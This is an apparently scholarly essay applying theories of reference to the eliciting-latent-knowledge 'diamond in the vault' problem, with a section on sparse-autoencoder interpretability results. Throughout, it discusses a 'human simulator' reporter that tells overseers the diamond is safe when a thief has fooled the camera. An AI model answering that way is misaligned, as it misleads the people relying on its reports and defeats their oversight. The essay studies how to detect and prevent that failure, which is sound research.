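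Papic considers two ways to reduce the number of candidate causes. The first, which Deutsch mentions, is to treat the cases as overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough alone, as when two snipers hit one target. Deutsch regards this as a general puzzle about causation that has no special bearing on reference. Papic answers that her cases are different, since a basketball's shape would not make it bounce without the right material. The second way is to distinguish the cause of an event from its background conditions. When a candle tips over and a house burns down, most people would call the candle the cause, although the fire also needed oxygen. But an event may have several causes in this sense, and which of them people single out depends on their interests, so the distinction cannot provide an objective basis for reference.

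Papic's last point is that Adam's intention passes the test too, since he would not have spoken if he had not intended to name something. Whether "being an elephant" passes also depends on what he intended. If he had resolved to give the name "elephant" to the next animal he saw, he would have said the same words to a mouse. Papic asks why a theory that already needs an intention to explain the naming should not let the intention's content help fix the reference, as the hybrid theory does.

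Some of her examples are easier to set aside than others. "Elephant" clearly doesn't refer to a location, and a defender of Deutsch could stipulate that only kinds are candidates, though "kind" would then be a very thin description. Wider kinds are harder to exclude. If the creature had not been a mammal, it would not have been an elephant, and Adam would presumably have kept quiet. Therefore, if being an elephant passes the test, being a mammal and being a vertebrate do too. Narrower kinds may fail, since Adam would probably have said the same words whether the elephant was African or Asian. Like adding more samples, the test doesn't rule out kinds that are too wide.

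Engineers could run a version of this test on a machine by changing one variable at a time in the world model and checking whether the model predicts that the person watching would give a different label. This would rule out the colour of the vault's walls but keep the carbon lattice, the pattern of light, the lamp and the camera's power supply. They would have to use scenes where the camera shows what is really there. When a thief has faked the image, the labeller says "yes" with or without a diamond, so the lattice would fail the test too.

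### The property that explains the others

Reinikainen justifies preferring one causally relevant property to the rest by looking for what explains the perceived properties that prompted the act of naming, whereas Deutsch looks for what explains the act itself.

He borrows the idea of a super-explanatory property from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau (2020). Such a property, like water's molecular structure, explains many of a kind's other properties and why they occur together. For a cat, Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau choose its evolutionary ancestry, and Reinikainen adds its genes and the conditions in which it grew up. Together these explain why the animal has whiskers, why it hunts and arguably why it is cute. Those traits do not explain the ancestry, genes and conditions in turn, because a tiger cub has whiskers, hunts and is cute without being a cat. So "cat" refers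 to whatever shares the super-explanatory property.

This gives sensible results for unusual samples. A speaker who has seen only very hairy cats might refuse to call a hairless one a cat, but on Reinikainen's account it would still be one, because the speaker need not be able to recognise the kind. Creatures on Mars that looked exactly like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry would not be tigers. For the same reason, a perfect fake diamond would not be a diamond.

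Reinikainen's rule also handles Papic's examples better than Deutsch's does. Adam's intention explains why he spoke, but neither that intention nor the animal's being in front of him explains why the animal has a trunk. Reinikainen grants that an act of naming has many explanations, including the speaker's wish to name something, but holds that not all of them bear on what the word refers to.

Wider kinds still have to go. A reviewer objected that being a feline or a mammal is super-explanatory too, only of different properties. Reinikainen replies with nested sets. Let *A* contain all the perceivable properties of a particular cat. Within it, let *C* contain those that its being a cat explains, *F* those that its being a feline explains, and *M* those that its being a mammal explains. Then:

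*M* ⊂ *F* ⊂ *C* ⊆ *A*

A made-up example shows how the reply works. Suppose a child notices ten things about a cat. Being a mammal explains why it is warm, has fur and is suckling kittens. Being a feline explains those three and also its retractable claws and rough tongue. Being a cat explains all five, and also why it fits in a lap, raises its tail to greet people, miaows at them and lets them pick it up. None of these kinds explains the tenth thing, a torn ear. Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau speak of explaining all the common properties of a kind, but Reinikainen settles for the vast majority, especially of those that people readily perceive. Being a cat explains nine of the ten, and the wider kinds explain at most five. Only being a cat is super-explanatory relative to what the child perceived, so "cat" refers to cats.

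Reinikainen's account improves on multiple grounding, which cannot exclude wider kinds. Being a monotreme explains why an echidna lays eggs but not why it has spines, so Reinikainen can exclude monotremes, the wider kind, without a foil or a sortal.

Dan Ryder had applied a similar idea to brain cells in 2004. According to Jutronić, he argued that a cell in the cortex learns to respond to features that occur together and represents the source of the features that shaped it. A cell shaped by neighing, hooves and manes stands for horses, while one shaped by more abstract features, such as spontaneous movement, stands for animals. One might hope to use the same account to settle what a variable in a trained network represents, but it applies only where a cell's content is already determinate.

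Kinds narrower than the intended one cause more trouble for Reinikainen's rule. Suppose that the child's cat is a Siamese, and that she also notices its dark face and blue eyes. Being a cat now explains nine things out of twelve, but being a Siamese explains eleven. The rule rules out wider kinds because the narrower kinds within them explain more, and for the same reason it picks the breed over the cat. It would pick a particular family of Siamese over the breed. The obvious repair is to use several samples. If the child also meets a tabby, being a Siamese explains nothing about it, and being a cat again explains the most overall. Reinikainen himself uses several samples to explain how people could ground a wider term like "animal", with the speaker perceiving various species and calling them all animals. So the rule is more plausible for a word with many varied groundings than for his opening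 case of one speaker and one cat.

He allows in a footnote that some sets of perceived properties may have more than one super-explanatory property, and he leaves this for later work. Schloeder argued in 2025 that such cases need not have an answer. He disputes an assumption shared by the pure and hybrid theories, that a successful baptism fixes one inner constitution, which then decides every later case. One of his examples is "mother". Until recently, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Now they can be different women, and Schloeder, following Friedrich Waismann, holds that nothing in the word's earlier meaning settles which of them is the mother. He concedes that "mother" may never have been the sort of word that people introduce by baptism, and rests his case on the chemical elements instead. If he is right, two of a machine's variables could each explain everything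 that people have noticed about diamonds, and choosing between them would be a decision about how to use the word "diamond" from now on.

Reinikainen also admits that he has no solution for time-slices. A speaker might have named a temporary portion of the kind instead of the whole kind, and both would presumably have had identical effects on her. He hopes for another causal solution. The problem hardly matters for cats, because nobody wants to name a temporary portion of the kind, but it matters a good deal in the vault. A variable that tracks the carbon lattice until the last labelled scene, and the picture on the screen after that, has had exactly the same effects on the labellers as a variable that tracks the lattice throughout. The two differ only in the scenes that the owner will need to ask about. An engineer would reject the first variable as contrived, probably rightly, but its causal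 history would not be the reason.

The rule also depends on which properties people perceived. Reinikainen speaks sometimes of the properties that a speaker perceives during the naming and sometimes of all the perceivable properties of the sample. For a machine, this difference could determine which variable the rule selects. Suppose that the people who supply the samples have seen diamonds only through the vault's camera. The pattern of light at the lens explains everything they have noticed, and so does the carbon lattice. If they then handle some diamonds, they find that the stones feel cold and scratch glass. The pattern of light explains neither property, so the rule excludes it. The machine's variable for a hard transparent object of a certain weight explains the scratches but not the cold. The lattice explains both, as well as the sparkle. With a long enough list of perceived properties,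 the rule selects the right variable without anyone having to think of a diamond as a mineral or know what it consists of.

An entry on this list is less likely to be false than a sortal is, because people are seldom wrong about whether a stone felt cold. In Reinikainen's theory, the perceived properties cause the speaker to name the thing, and she never needs to list them. But an engineer applying the theory to a machine does need a list, and must decide what counts as perceived, whether sparkle is one property or several, and how many properties make a vast majority. The procedure is then close to Stanford and Kitcher's hybrid theory, which also starts from a list of noticed properties. The engineer still has to describe how diamonds look and feel, though not what a diamond is.

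## How would the hybrid theory be applied to a machine's world model?

Suppose the hybrid theory clearly implies that "diamond" refers to a certain mineral. That still doesn't answer the vault owner's question, because a reporter reads variables inside the predictor, and Devitt and Sterelny didn't set out to explain those variables.

### From the mineral to the variable

Answering the owner's question involves two relations. Reference links the word "diamond" to the mineral, and representation links some variable in the machine to the same mineral. Interpretability researchers sometimes blur a similar distinction. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), they use "feature" both for a component of a network, such as a neuron, and for a property of the input, such as showing the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper calls the component a vehicle and what it stands for its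 content. An engineer can use a theory of reference to identify which content to look for, but she still has to find the vehicle.

If she searches for a variable that has one value whenever there is a diamond on the pedestal and another whenever there isn't, she might find one that matches the diamond without representing it. A car's trip meter, which counts the miles since the last fill-up, varies closely with the fuel in the tank but represents distance. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle still represents fuel, although its reading no longer varies with the fuel level. In the vault, the guards might always switch off the lamp over the pedestal when they take the diamond away for cleaning. A variable for the lamp would then match the diamond in every labelled scene, but it would stop matching if a thief took the diamond and left the lamp on.

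*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defines a representation as a component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system. This definition explains why the stuck gauge is failing at its function, while a lamp variable that reads "on" during a theft is working properly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring theories that tie content to function over theories that appeal only to causes.

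In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever describe a network trained to detect stop signs. They argue that its training shows only that the network responds to some property that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. That property may be too complicated for anyone to express. A few bits of coloured tape can change how the network classifies a sign that a human driver would still recognise. Two networks trained on the same photographs may also classify new ones differently, in which case they can't both be detecting exactly the same property.

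One way to find out what a variable represents is to look at how it causally relates to the other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that an internal variable gets its content from its causal role, provided that the system's inputs and outputs already have contents. In its example, two hidden units together play the role of a variable for whether two facial expressions are the same, so they represent sameness of expression. In the vault, the inputs are actions and camera images. Suppose that a thief shows the camera a recording of the stone in place and then lifts the stone. A variable that changes when he lifts it has the role of something on the pedestal, and one that stays the same has the role of something in the image. The paper adds that a network that only approximately fits a causal model strictly implements a slightly different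 one. Real networks will probably fit only approximately, so someone has to decide how close the fit must be.

### Five steps

The hybrid theory's conditions suggest a procedure for locating human concepts in a machine's world model. The procedure is easiest to state for the setting that Christiano and colleagues use, where the world model is a Bayes net, provided that the arrows stand for causes.

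1. Collect groundings, occasions on which people in perceptual contact with a diamond called it one.
2. State the sortal under which those people thought of it, such as "mineral".
3. For each grounding, trace in the model which variables caused the people to use the word.
4. Discard any variable whose content does not fall under the sortal.
5. Return what is left, the candidate set.

Let *C*(*g*) contain the variables that, according to the model, caused people to say "diamond" in grounding *g*. Then:

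candidate set = the variables that belong to *C*(*g*) for every grounding *g* and represent something that falls under the sortal

The owner is a poor source of groundings because he probably borrowed the word, and on the hybrid theory what he means by it depends on miners and jewellers he has never met. They would have to supply the grounding occasions, or someone would have to find them in records. The engineer must then decide which occasions count. People who label a video may be in perceptual contact with a screen rather than a diamond. Some of the stones will have been quartz, so if she insists on a match with *every* grounding, she has the same problem with impure samples as Stanford and Kitcher. She also can't use a grounding that the model can't represent. A predictor that has learned only about one room has no variables for a mine, so she would have to train it more widely or use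 only scenes from the vault.

For the sortal, she depends on what the original speakers had in mind. This may have been implicit, so they may be unable to report it. She could show them doubtful cases and infer the category from what they refuse to call a diamond. She still has to write down a definite phrase, and the theory doesn't determine whether that phrase should be "mineral", "gemstone" or "solid object". She also needs an account of what the phrase means in the machine's terms, which is the original problem again for a different word.

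Tracing the causes requires access to the network's internals and help from interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network do. They can reuse the test suggested for Deutsch's theory, changing one variable at a time. But a real network doesn't come divided into variables. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers call features, including single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts, directions in the space of activations, which combine many neurons, and components of circuits. The variables the test starts from depend on which kind of feature the researchers choose.

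The engineer also has to judge which causes matter. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, observes that any use of "gold" stands in many causal relations, including relations to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks, and that nothing in these relations shows which is the right one. He concludes, following Putnam's later work, that a causal account of reference has to include the speaker's desire to refer to that particular metal. A machine's world model contains the causes but may not contain what the speakers wanted. If the lamp and the camera's power supply pass the causal test, the engineer has to rely on the sortal to exclude them.

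The sortal is hard to apply. "Mineral" is true or false of stones, not of patterns of activation, so she can't check a variable against it without already knowing what the variable represents. The formula doesn't explain how to find that out. Someone has to study each candidate's causal role, as in the example of the thief's recording, and decide what it stands for. If that succeeds and only one candidate is left, the reporter can use it. If several are left, someone has to choose between them or accept that the question is ambiguous. If none are left, either the speakers named nothing or the sortal was false. Only a worked example can show how many are likely to be left.

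Every step therefore depends on human judgement, but the judgements are made before the theft. They concern words, samples and the workings of the model, and people could make them slowly and check them against one another. The owner never has to judge whether a particular scene is what it seems.

### What a system's output is about

Cappelen and Dever offer a theory that might cover representation as well as reference. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants. Lucie applies for a mortgage, gets a score of 550, and asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but she learns nothing from them. Cappelen and Dever think the content of a system's output depends on the system's history and surroundings, just as a banknote's value depends on what people do with it and can't be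 discovered by examining its atoms.

Kripke's picture doesn't apply directly to SmartCredit, because the network has never pointed at anything and has no intention to use a term as its teachers did. Cappelen and Dever treat these requirements as peculiarities of human beings and find a substitute in the network's training. Programmers collect old cases that people have marked "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function measures how far the network's outputs are from those marks, and training adjusts the network to improve its score. This process replaces the baptism, so SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because training scored them against high risk. Cappelen and Dever keep Kripke's idea that a speaker can refer to something without knowing what fixes the reference, and they don't require a sortal.

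Something like a descriptive element returns when a causal theory has to deal with mistakes in the training labels. Suppose a programmer called Pat wrongly marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk. Has Pat trained the network on high risk, or on the property of being high risk or one of A, B and C? On one version of the theory, the output is about whatever property the cases with the same mark in fact share. On another, it is about the property Pat intended to mark. The second version easily handles a few errors, but it relies on what a person had in mind, as the hybrid theory does.

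The scoring function used in training may also affect what the output is about. The Brier score squares the gap between the network's probability and the truth, while log-loss uses a logarithm. If the network lowers its estimate for a high-risk applicant from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent but the log-loss penalty rises by half, so training on log-loss discourages extreme errors more strongly. Cappelen and Dever imagine that, because of such differences, the output is about high risk under one version of their theory, and under another it is about being either a bitcoin speculator or some other sort of high-risk applicant. They adapt a principle of Timothy Williamson's to choose between versions, preferring the one that gives the system's users the most knowledge. The choice can then depend on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators.

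In the vault, this principle could make the meaning of an answer depend on how common theft is. If thieves were common and cameras easy to fool, people might learn more from a human simulator by taking its "yes" to mean only that the scene looks safe, since on that reading its answers would usually be true. That would be an odd result, because the owner asked about the diamond.

Appealing to Pat's intention gives a better result. If the labellers meant to mark the presence of a diamond, then the reporter's "yes" means that the diamond is there. But "yes" has this meaning for both the direct translator and the human simulator, because both were trained on the same labels. The theory implies that the human simulator's answer is false when a thief has fooled the camera, but it doesn't help find the variable the reporter should have used to answer correctly.

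Cappelen and Dever set aside the content of internal states that never appear as output, and they deny that examining a system's computational structure will reveal content. That denial may be right for SmartCredit's outputs, but the predictor's variables differ because nobody labels them. Training scores the predictor on how well it predicts video, so the nearest equivalent of a baptism would make its outputs about video and leave its inner variables without any content of their own.

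### Watching a variable form

One proposal in AI alignment applies the idea of a term's history to the inside of the network. If a reporter learns only from people's answers, training could treat the predictor's parts as blank symbols and give them whatever interpretation makes those answers true, even if "diamond" then corresponds to the predictor's variable for eggs. The proposal would instead train the reporter on the work of interpretability researchers. People would ask it what a particular piece of the network represents and compare its reply with the researchers' conclusion.

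The reporter would also follow the network through its training. For each part of the network, it would have the earlier states, its own earlier interpretations of them, and the training data from before, during and after. If the network were about to learn from pictures of cats, researchers could expect a part that recognises cats to form, and the reporter could track that part as the network grew. According to the proposal, structure alone isn't enough to interpret a model. Without its labels, a model of the solar system might be mistaken for a model of an atom.

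The stated limits are considerable. Interpretability research would have to improve a great deal first. The reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made. Doing the work by hand would take too much labour, and it would be harder to notice when a simple edge detector first forms than when a cat recogniser does. The network's ontology might also change so abruptly that nobody could connect the new parts with the old ones. Even complete success would show only what the predictor believes, which may be false.

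The comparison with baptism is also loose. Nobody attaches a word to a variable when it forms, so an engineer can't learn what "diamond" refers to from the variable's origin. The qua problem also applies to variables, since a part that forms while a network is learning from pictures of cats might respond to fur rather than cats. But a variable's history could still be good evidence of what it represents. Suppose the predictor has a single variable for the stone and its image until the training videos include footage from faulty cameras, and the variable then splits in two. Someone who watched the split could see which half tracked the stone, which might be less clear from the finished network.

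Tracking would also show when a variable had drifted. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might become better than its teachers at finding cancer, discover a more useful medical category, or end up following some meaningless feature of blood chemistry. They doubt that there is always a fact about whether its output is still about cancer, and expect that people will sometimes have to decide.

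Philosophers disagree about whether history fixes content or only provides evidence of it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses the Swampman, an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without that person's past. On theories that derive content from history, his thoughts are about nothing. The dispute matters less to an engineer, because a copy of the predictor on another computer would make the same predictions, and the same reporter would work on it, whatever philosophers concluded about the copy's history.

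### Borrowing the word from people

A language model may seem to make all of this unnecessary. It learns from text written by people, who already use "diamond" to refer to diamonds. Perhaps the model borrows the word from them, just as someone who knows little about Feynman can still use his name to refer to him, and the owner can ask the model about the vault.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the idea that language models can borrow the reference of their words from human speakers. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a one-sentence article wrongly claiming that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would say nothing, because they don't belong, as Luke does, to a community whose use of the name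 goes back to Peano. If a language model that learned from the same article also belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen think the way models use language is some reason to count them as members, but they don't claim to have settled the question. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything, even if its words do.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that reference requires even less. If a page of a biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare. So does the same name in the output of a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on the reference of the original. Names that no human text contains are harder to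 explain. They asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a historical person and describe him, and it produced "Marion Starlight", whose life matches Robespierre's. Lederman and Mahowald take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. An owner also couldn't use borrowing to find out what a model meant by a word it had invented for something people have never named.

Several philosophers doubt that models can borrow words. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke requires an intention for borrowing, and that it is an open question whether models intend anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the same objection. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Kripke's principles to argue that models can borrow words, and Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that his argument is needlessly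 controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a chain of borrowing connects human speakers to the model, but still holds that a model's outputs can be true or false.

Ostertag also argues that a word's history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, since oxygen was present whenever H₂O was. This is the qua problem again, and the hybrid theory helps Mandelkern and Linzen answer it. The people who grounded "water" thought of it as a kind of liquid, and the oxygen in a river is not a liquid. Borrowers don't need to think of water that way, so if a model can borrow the word, its "water" would also refer to H₂O. The objection about intentions remains, because the hybrid theory doesn't show that a model can borrow words.

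But even if the defenders of borrowing are right, they have explained only what the model's word refers to, which settles little about what is inside the model. When the program that copies words at random outputs "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare, yet no variable in the program holds any information about him.

Suppose two models learned from the same text. When the owner asks whether the diamond is still there, one answers from its variable for the carbon lattice, and the other is a human simulator. "Diamond" has the same history in both models, so it refers to the same mineral, but they give different answers after a successful theft. Borrowed reference explains why the second model's "yes" is false, rather than meaningless or a comment on the video, but it doesn't show which variable the answer came from.

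*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related complaint that inherited histories connect a model's words with earlier human uses but leave something underdescribed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Pavlick's view that researchers should study the model's representations to find out whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. An engineer who did this for the vault couldn't just search for a variable that responds to the word "diamond", because that variable might be just as active when the model reads that the diamond has gone.

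## Does the hybrid theory pick out a single variable?

The procedure is easiest to judge if the engineer has already done her hardest task, finding out what each of the predictor's variables represents. She starts with a single grounding, in which a jeweller looks at the stone on the pedestal through the vault's camera and says "That's a diamond", thinking of what he sees as a kind of material substance. At least seven of the predictor's variables are candidates for what "diamond" refers to.

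| Candidate variable | A kind of material substance? | Value if a thief swaps in a laboratory-grown stone |
|---|---|---|
| The carbon lattice | Yes | Yes |
| The lattice, if it came from a mine | Yes | No |
| The lattice, with natural isotope proportions | Yes | Yes, if the new stone grew from ordinary carbon |
| The lattice, from a mine and with natural isotope proportions | Yes | No |
| The individual stone | No | No |
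| The stone's present time-slice | No | No |
| The camera image | No | Yes |

Isotope proportions are relevant because natural carbon is mostly carbon-12 with a little carbon-13, but a laboratory can grow a diamond from nearly pure carbon-12.

All seven candidates pass the simplest form of the causal test, in which the engineer sets a variable to "no" and checks what the model then predicts the jeweller will say. The simplest way to make any of the first six false is to empty the pedestal, and a blank screen makes the seventh false. In both cases, the model predicts that the jeweller will no longer say "diamond".

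The sortal then rules out three of the candidates. An individual stone is a sample of a substance rather than a kind of substance, and a moment in the stone's history is not a kind either. A pattern of light isn't a substance. Ruling out the camera image matters most, because a reporter that relied on it would answer "yes" throughout a successful theft.

The other four are all kinds of material substance, so the sortal doesn't rule them out. "Mined diamond" can count as a kind because people classify substances by origin. Whisky, for example, has to come from Scotland to be Scotch. People also classify water by its isotopes when they call some of it heavy, and the sortal allows that too.

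A narrower sortal would settle the matter, but the jeweller may never have thought about laboratory-grown stones, so the engineer would be choosing the answer when she chose the phrase. A laboratory-grown stone would be a diamond under the sortal "crystal structure" but not under "mineral", a word mineralogists usually reserve for substances that form naturally.

The description "a kind of material substance" also fits kinds that are too wide, such as carbon. Foils can rule these out, because anyone who denies that pencil lead is diamond has ruled out carbon. The narrower kinds are harder to rule out.

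### Counting what is left

If the engineer adds a thousand more groundings, each in a different mined stone with natural isotope proportions, she still has the same four candidates.

The reason is general. Let *p*₁, … , *p*ₘ be further properties that every sample so far has had, and that the model represents separately. For any selection *A* of these properties, there is a narrower kind:

*K*(*A*) = everything that has the carbon lattice and all the properties in *A*

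There are 2ᵐ possible selections, including the empty one, which gives the plain lattice. With *m* = 2 there are 4 kinds, and with *m* = 10 there are 1,024, or fewer if some of the properties can't occur without others in the model. Every past sample has all *m* properties, so it belongs to all these kinds. Another sample with all *m* properties also belongs to all of them, so it doesn't rule any out.

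If jewellers agree to call a stone a diamond even though it lacks one of the properties, they rule out every kind that requires that property, which is half of the total. A single laboratory-grown stone can therefore rule out kinds that no number of mined stones could. To get down to one kind, the engineer needs, for each of the *m* properties, a grounding that lacks it, and someone has to have thought of those properties first.

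If anything, 2ᵐ is too low, because it counts only kinds that require some list of properties. A rule like "the lattice, if it came from a mine or has natural isotope proportions" also fits every past sample. A crystal can have or lack *m* properties in 2ᵐ combinations, and the past samples settle whether the rule includes the crystal for only one of these, so 2 to the power of (2ᵐ − 1) rules fit, or 8 when *m* is 2. Most of these rules are so contrived that a hybrid theorist could fairly deny that they describe kinds, but "mined diamond" isn't that contrived.

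Gold is a real case with *m* = 1. As Schloeder notes, gold has only one stable isotope, so no ordinary lump could have shown whether "gold" refers to the element or to that isotope.

Chemists faced a question like this in 1913. Frederick Soddy had found that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances. Those that shared a place differed in weight, but no chemical analysis could separate them. One was a decay product of radium, then called Radium G, with a calculated atomic weight of 206.0, while lead's listed weight was 207.1. Soddy wrote that such products should be lead, while his colleague Alexander Russell believed that Radium G was another element that nobody could separate from lead. Schloeder finds no sign in the publications of the time that anyone asked which answer fitted the established meaning of the word. Both ways of speaking continued for about a decade,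 until chemists settled on speaking of isotopes of one element. He concludes that past use had left the question open and that the chemists made a choice.

This is an argument from silence, and the chemists may have cared more about the periodic table than about the word. Schloeder replies that if "lead" already referred to both substances, adopting Russell's usage would have meant changing a truth about lead for convenience, and scientists ought to have minded. They might have minded less than he thinks, since people redefine technical terms fairly often. But if he is right, the engineer could study every past use of "diamond" without learning whether isotope proportions matter.

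Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, agree that the causal account cannot fix a unique referent, and they let future theorists help settle what a term refers to. That works quite well for the word "lead", but the vault's owner needs an answer before the theft.

### What made a difference to the jeweller

Stanford and Kitcher's version of the hybrid theory does much better here, because it depends on what each feature of a sample contributed to the properties that people noticed. Suppose jewellers have noticed that diamonds scratch glass, sparkle, and feel cold. A feature belongs to the referent only if it is part of the samples' inner constitution and helped to cause all three properties.

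Coming from a mine is excluded because it is not part of a stone's inner constitution. It also made no difference to what the jewellers noticed, since a crystal with the same lattice would scratch glass whether it grew underground or in a factory. Isotope proportions are part of the inner constitution, and they affect how well a diamond conducts heat and so, very slightly, how cold it feels. But they contribute almost nothing to its ability to scratch glass. That depends on the bonds between the atoms, which depend on the atoms' electrons and nuclear charge and hardly at all on the number of neutrons. Failing to help explain this one property is enough to exclude isotope proportions.

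Only the plain lattice is left. The same reasoning would reduce 1,024 candidates to one, as long as the list included at least one thing that each of the ten extra properties, taken separately, didn't contribute to. The reasoning would work even if nobody had ever called a laboratory-grown stone a diamond, because the engineer can use the predictor's own model of how the properties arise. This is the hybrid theory's best case, and most people would probably accept the result.

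The engineer has to follow the mechanism inside the model, because changing one ingredient at a time is not enough. If she replaced half of the model's carbon atoms with silicon to check whether the lattice has to be pure carbon, she would get a form of silicon carbide, which jewellers sell as moissanite and which also scratches glass, sparkles and feels cold. The requirement of pure carbon would then drop out along with the isotopes, and the remaining variable would read "yes" for a common imitation. Stanford and Kitcher's definition avoids this because it concerns what contributed to the properties in the actual samples. A diamond scratches glass because of the bonds between its carbon atoms, even though other bonds could have had the same effect. A predictor that had learned only how diamonds look and what they scratch might not represent this mechanism.

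Papic's point about the microscopic elephant also applies. A diamond too small to see would not have sparkled or felt cold to anyone, so being larger than a speck of dust contributed to everything on the list. A defender can reply that size is not part of a stone's constitution. That seems right, but then if a thief ground the owner's stone to powder and left the powder on the pedestal, the lattice variable would still be "yes".

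People have long applied the word "jade" to two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which look and feel alike but have different compositions and crystal structures. Neither mineral fits every sample, so the problem is the opposite of the one with diamond, where too many kinds did. Quartz also has whatever nephrite and jadeite share, such as silicon and oxygen. If quartz is a foil, Stanford and Kitcher's test rules out every candidate, and their definition implies that "jade" refers to nothing.

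That is hard to accept, because people buy and sell jade without confusion. In a passage that Schloeder quotes, Kripke says that if a supposedly uniform sample of gold turned out not to be uniform, people might declare that there were two kinds of gold, or they might drop the word. With jade, people recognized two kinds. An engineer could do the same and have the reporter answer "yes" if either mineral were present, which would be a definite function of two variables. But she would have taken that function from the way people use the word, not from the causal test.

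### Answering only when the candidates agree

Papic requires a kind term to have exactly one referent, but a reporter might not need one. It could answer "yes" when every variable in the candidate set reads "yes", "no" when every one reads "no", and "unclear" otherwise. If the set contains the right variable, every definite answer matches it, because a definite answer requires all the variables to agree. Including a wrong candidate then only makes some more answers "unclear".

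This makes the reporter tolerant of the engineer's mistakes. If a thief leaves a glass copy on the pedestal, all four lattice variables read "no", and the reporter answers "no". If the engineer had forgotten to exclude the camera image, that variable would have read "yes" and the reporter would have answered "unclear", but the system could still reject the plan because of that answer.

A plan that swaps in a laboratory-grown stone is a harder test. Suppose the replacement was grown from ordinary carbon. The variables for the plain lattice and the lattice with natural isotope proportions both have the value "yes", but the two that require a mine have the value "no". The reporter outputs "unclear" and the system rejects the plan, so the owner keeps his stone.

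Now suppose Stanford and Kitcher's test has reduced the set to the plain lattice. The reporter answers "yes", the plan goes ahead, and the thief has the original. On this plan, the owner is better off if the hybrid theory fails to pick out a single variable than if it succeeds.

The theory is right about the general word "diamond", since most people would call a laboratory-grown diamond a diamond. But the owner wants to know about one particular stone. In the report by Christiano and colleagues, the question is whether the diamond is *still* on the pedestal, and a new stone can't still be there. The engineer excluded the variable for the individual stone because it isn't a kind of substance. That was correct for the general word but not for the phrase "the diamond". For that phrase she would have to run the procedure again with a sortal such as "material object", and the candidates would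 include the stone's time-slices and the stone without its outermost atoms.

A reporter that answers "yes" or "no" only when the candidates agree can also be too cautious. The plain lattice is the widest of the 2ᵐ kinds and the kind that requires all *m* properties is the narrowest, so anything that belongs to the narrowest belongs to the rest. The reporter therefore answers "yes" only when the stone has all *m* properties, and "no" only when the lattice is missing. Suppose there are ten properties, and a harmless plan has a 90 per cent chance of preserving each one, independently of the others. The plan will preserve all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, so the reporter would answer "unclear" for most of the plans that the owner should accept.

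The rule is useless if its list of properties includes "no later than the last grounding". The owner's stone may last for centuries, but at each grounding people were in contact only with a time-slice of a stone, and none of those time-slices came after the last grounding. Every time-slice in a future scene comes after it, so the narrowest kind would always be absent from the scenes the owner needs to ask about, and the reporter could never answer "yes". Reinikainen has no causal solution for temporal portions of a kind, and the sortal excludes them only if "kind" already means something that lasts. The engineer therefore has to remove the property by deciding which properties could matter to whether something is a diamond, and the reporter's usefulness depends on that decision.

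### Whether a network has a fixed set of variables

The count also assumes that the predictor has a definite set of variables. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for such a set in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and ideally stands for one thing. The researchers choose how many entries there are.

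Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined whether sparse autoencoders find units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They used eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on the larger Gemma 2 2B.

Their first technique, stitching, takes latents from a larger autoencoder and adds them to a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder then rebuilds the activity more accurately, the new latent added information that was missing. If it does worse, the new latent duplicates information that was already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by how closely their directions matched. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder had no close counterpart in the smallest.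 One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest autoencoder did considerably worse on text where that latent was active. The average error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304.

Some latents also split. Earlier researchers had found that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues found that latents can also merge into more complex ones. They illustrate this with nine coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe these with six latents, three for colour and three for shape, using two at a time. A larger one can have a latent for each coloured shape, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. Training favours the second arrangement because it rewards using few latents at a time.

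To see how common such compounds were, they trained a further autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions in one of the larger dictionaries. It split each latent into about four parts on average. A latent for Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. The parts accounted for 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent out of five for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

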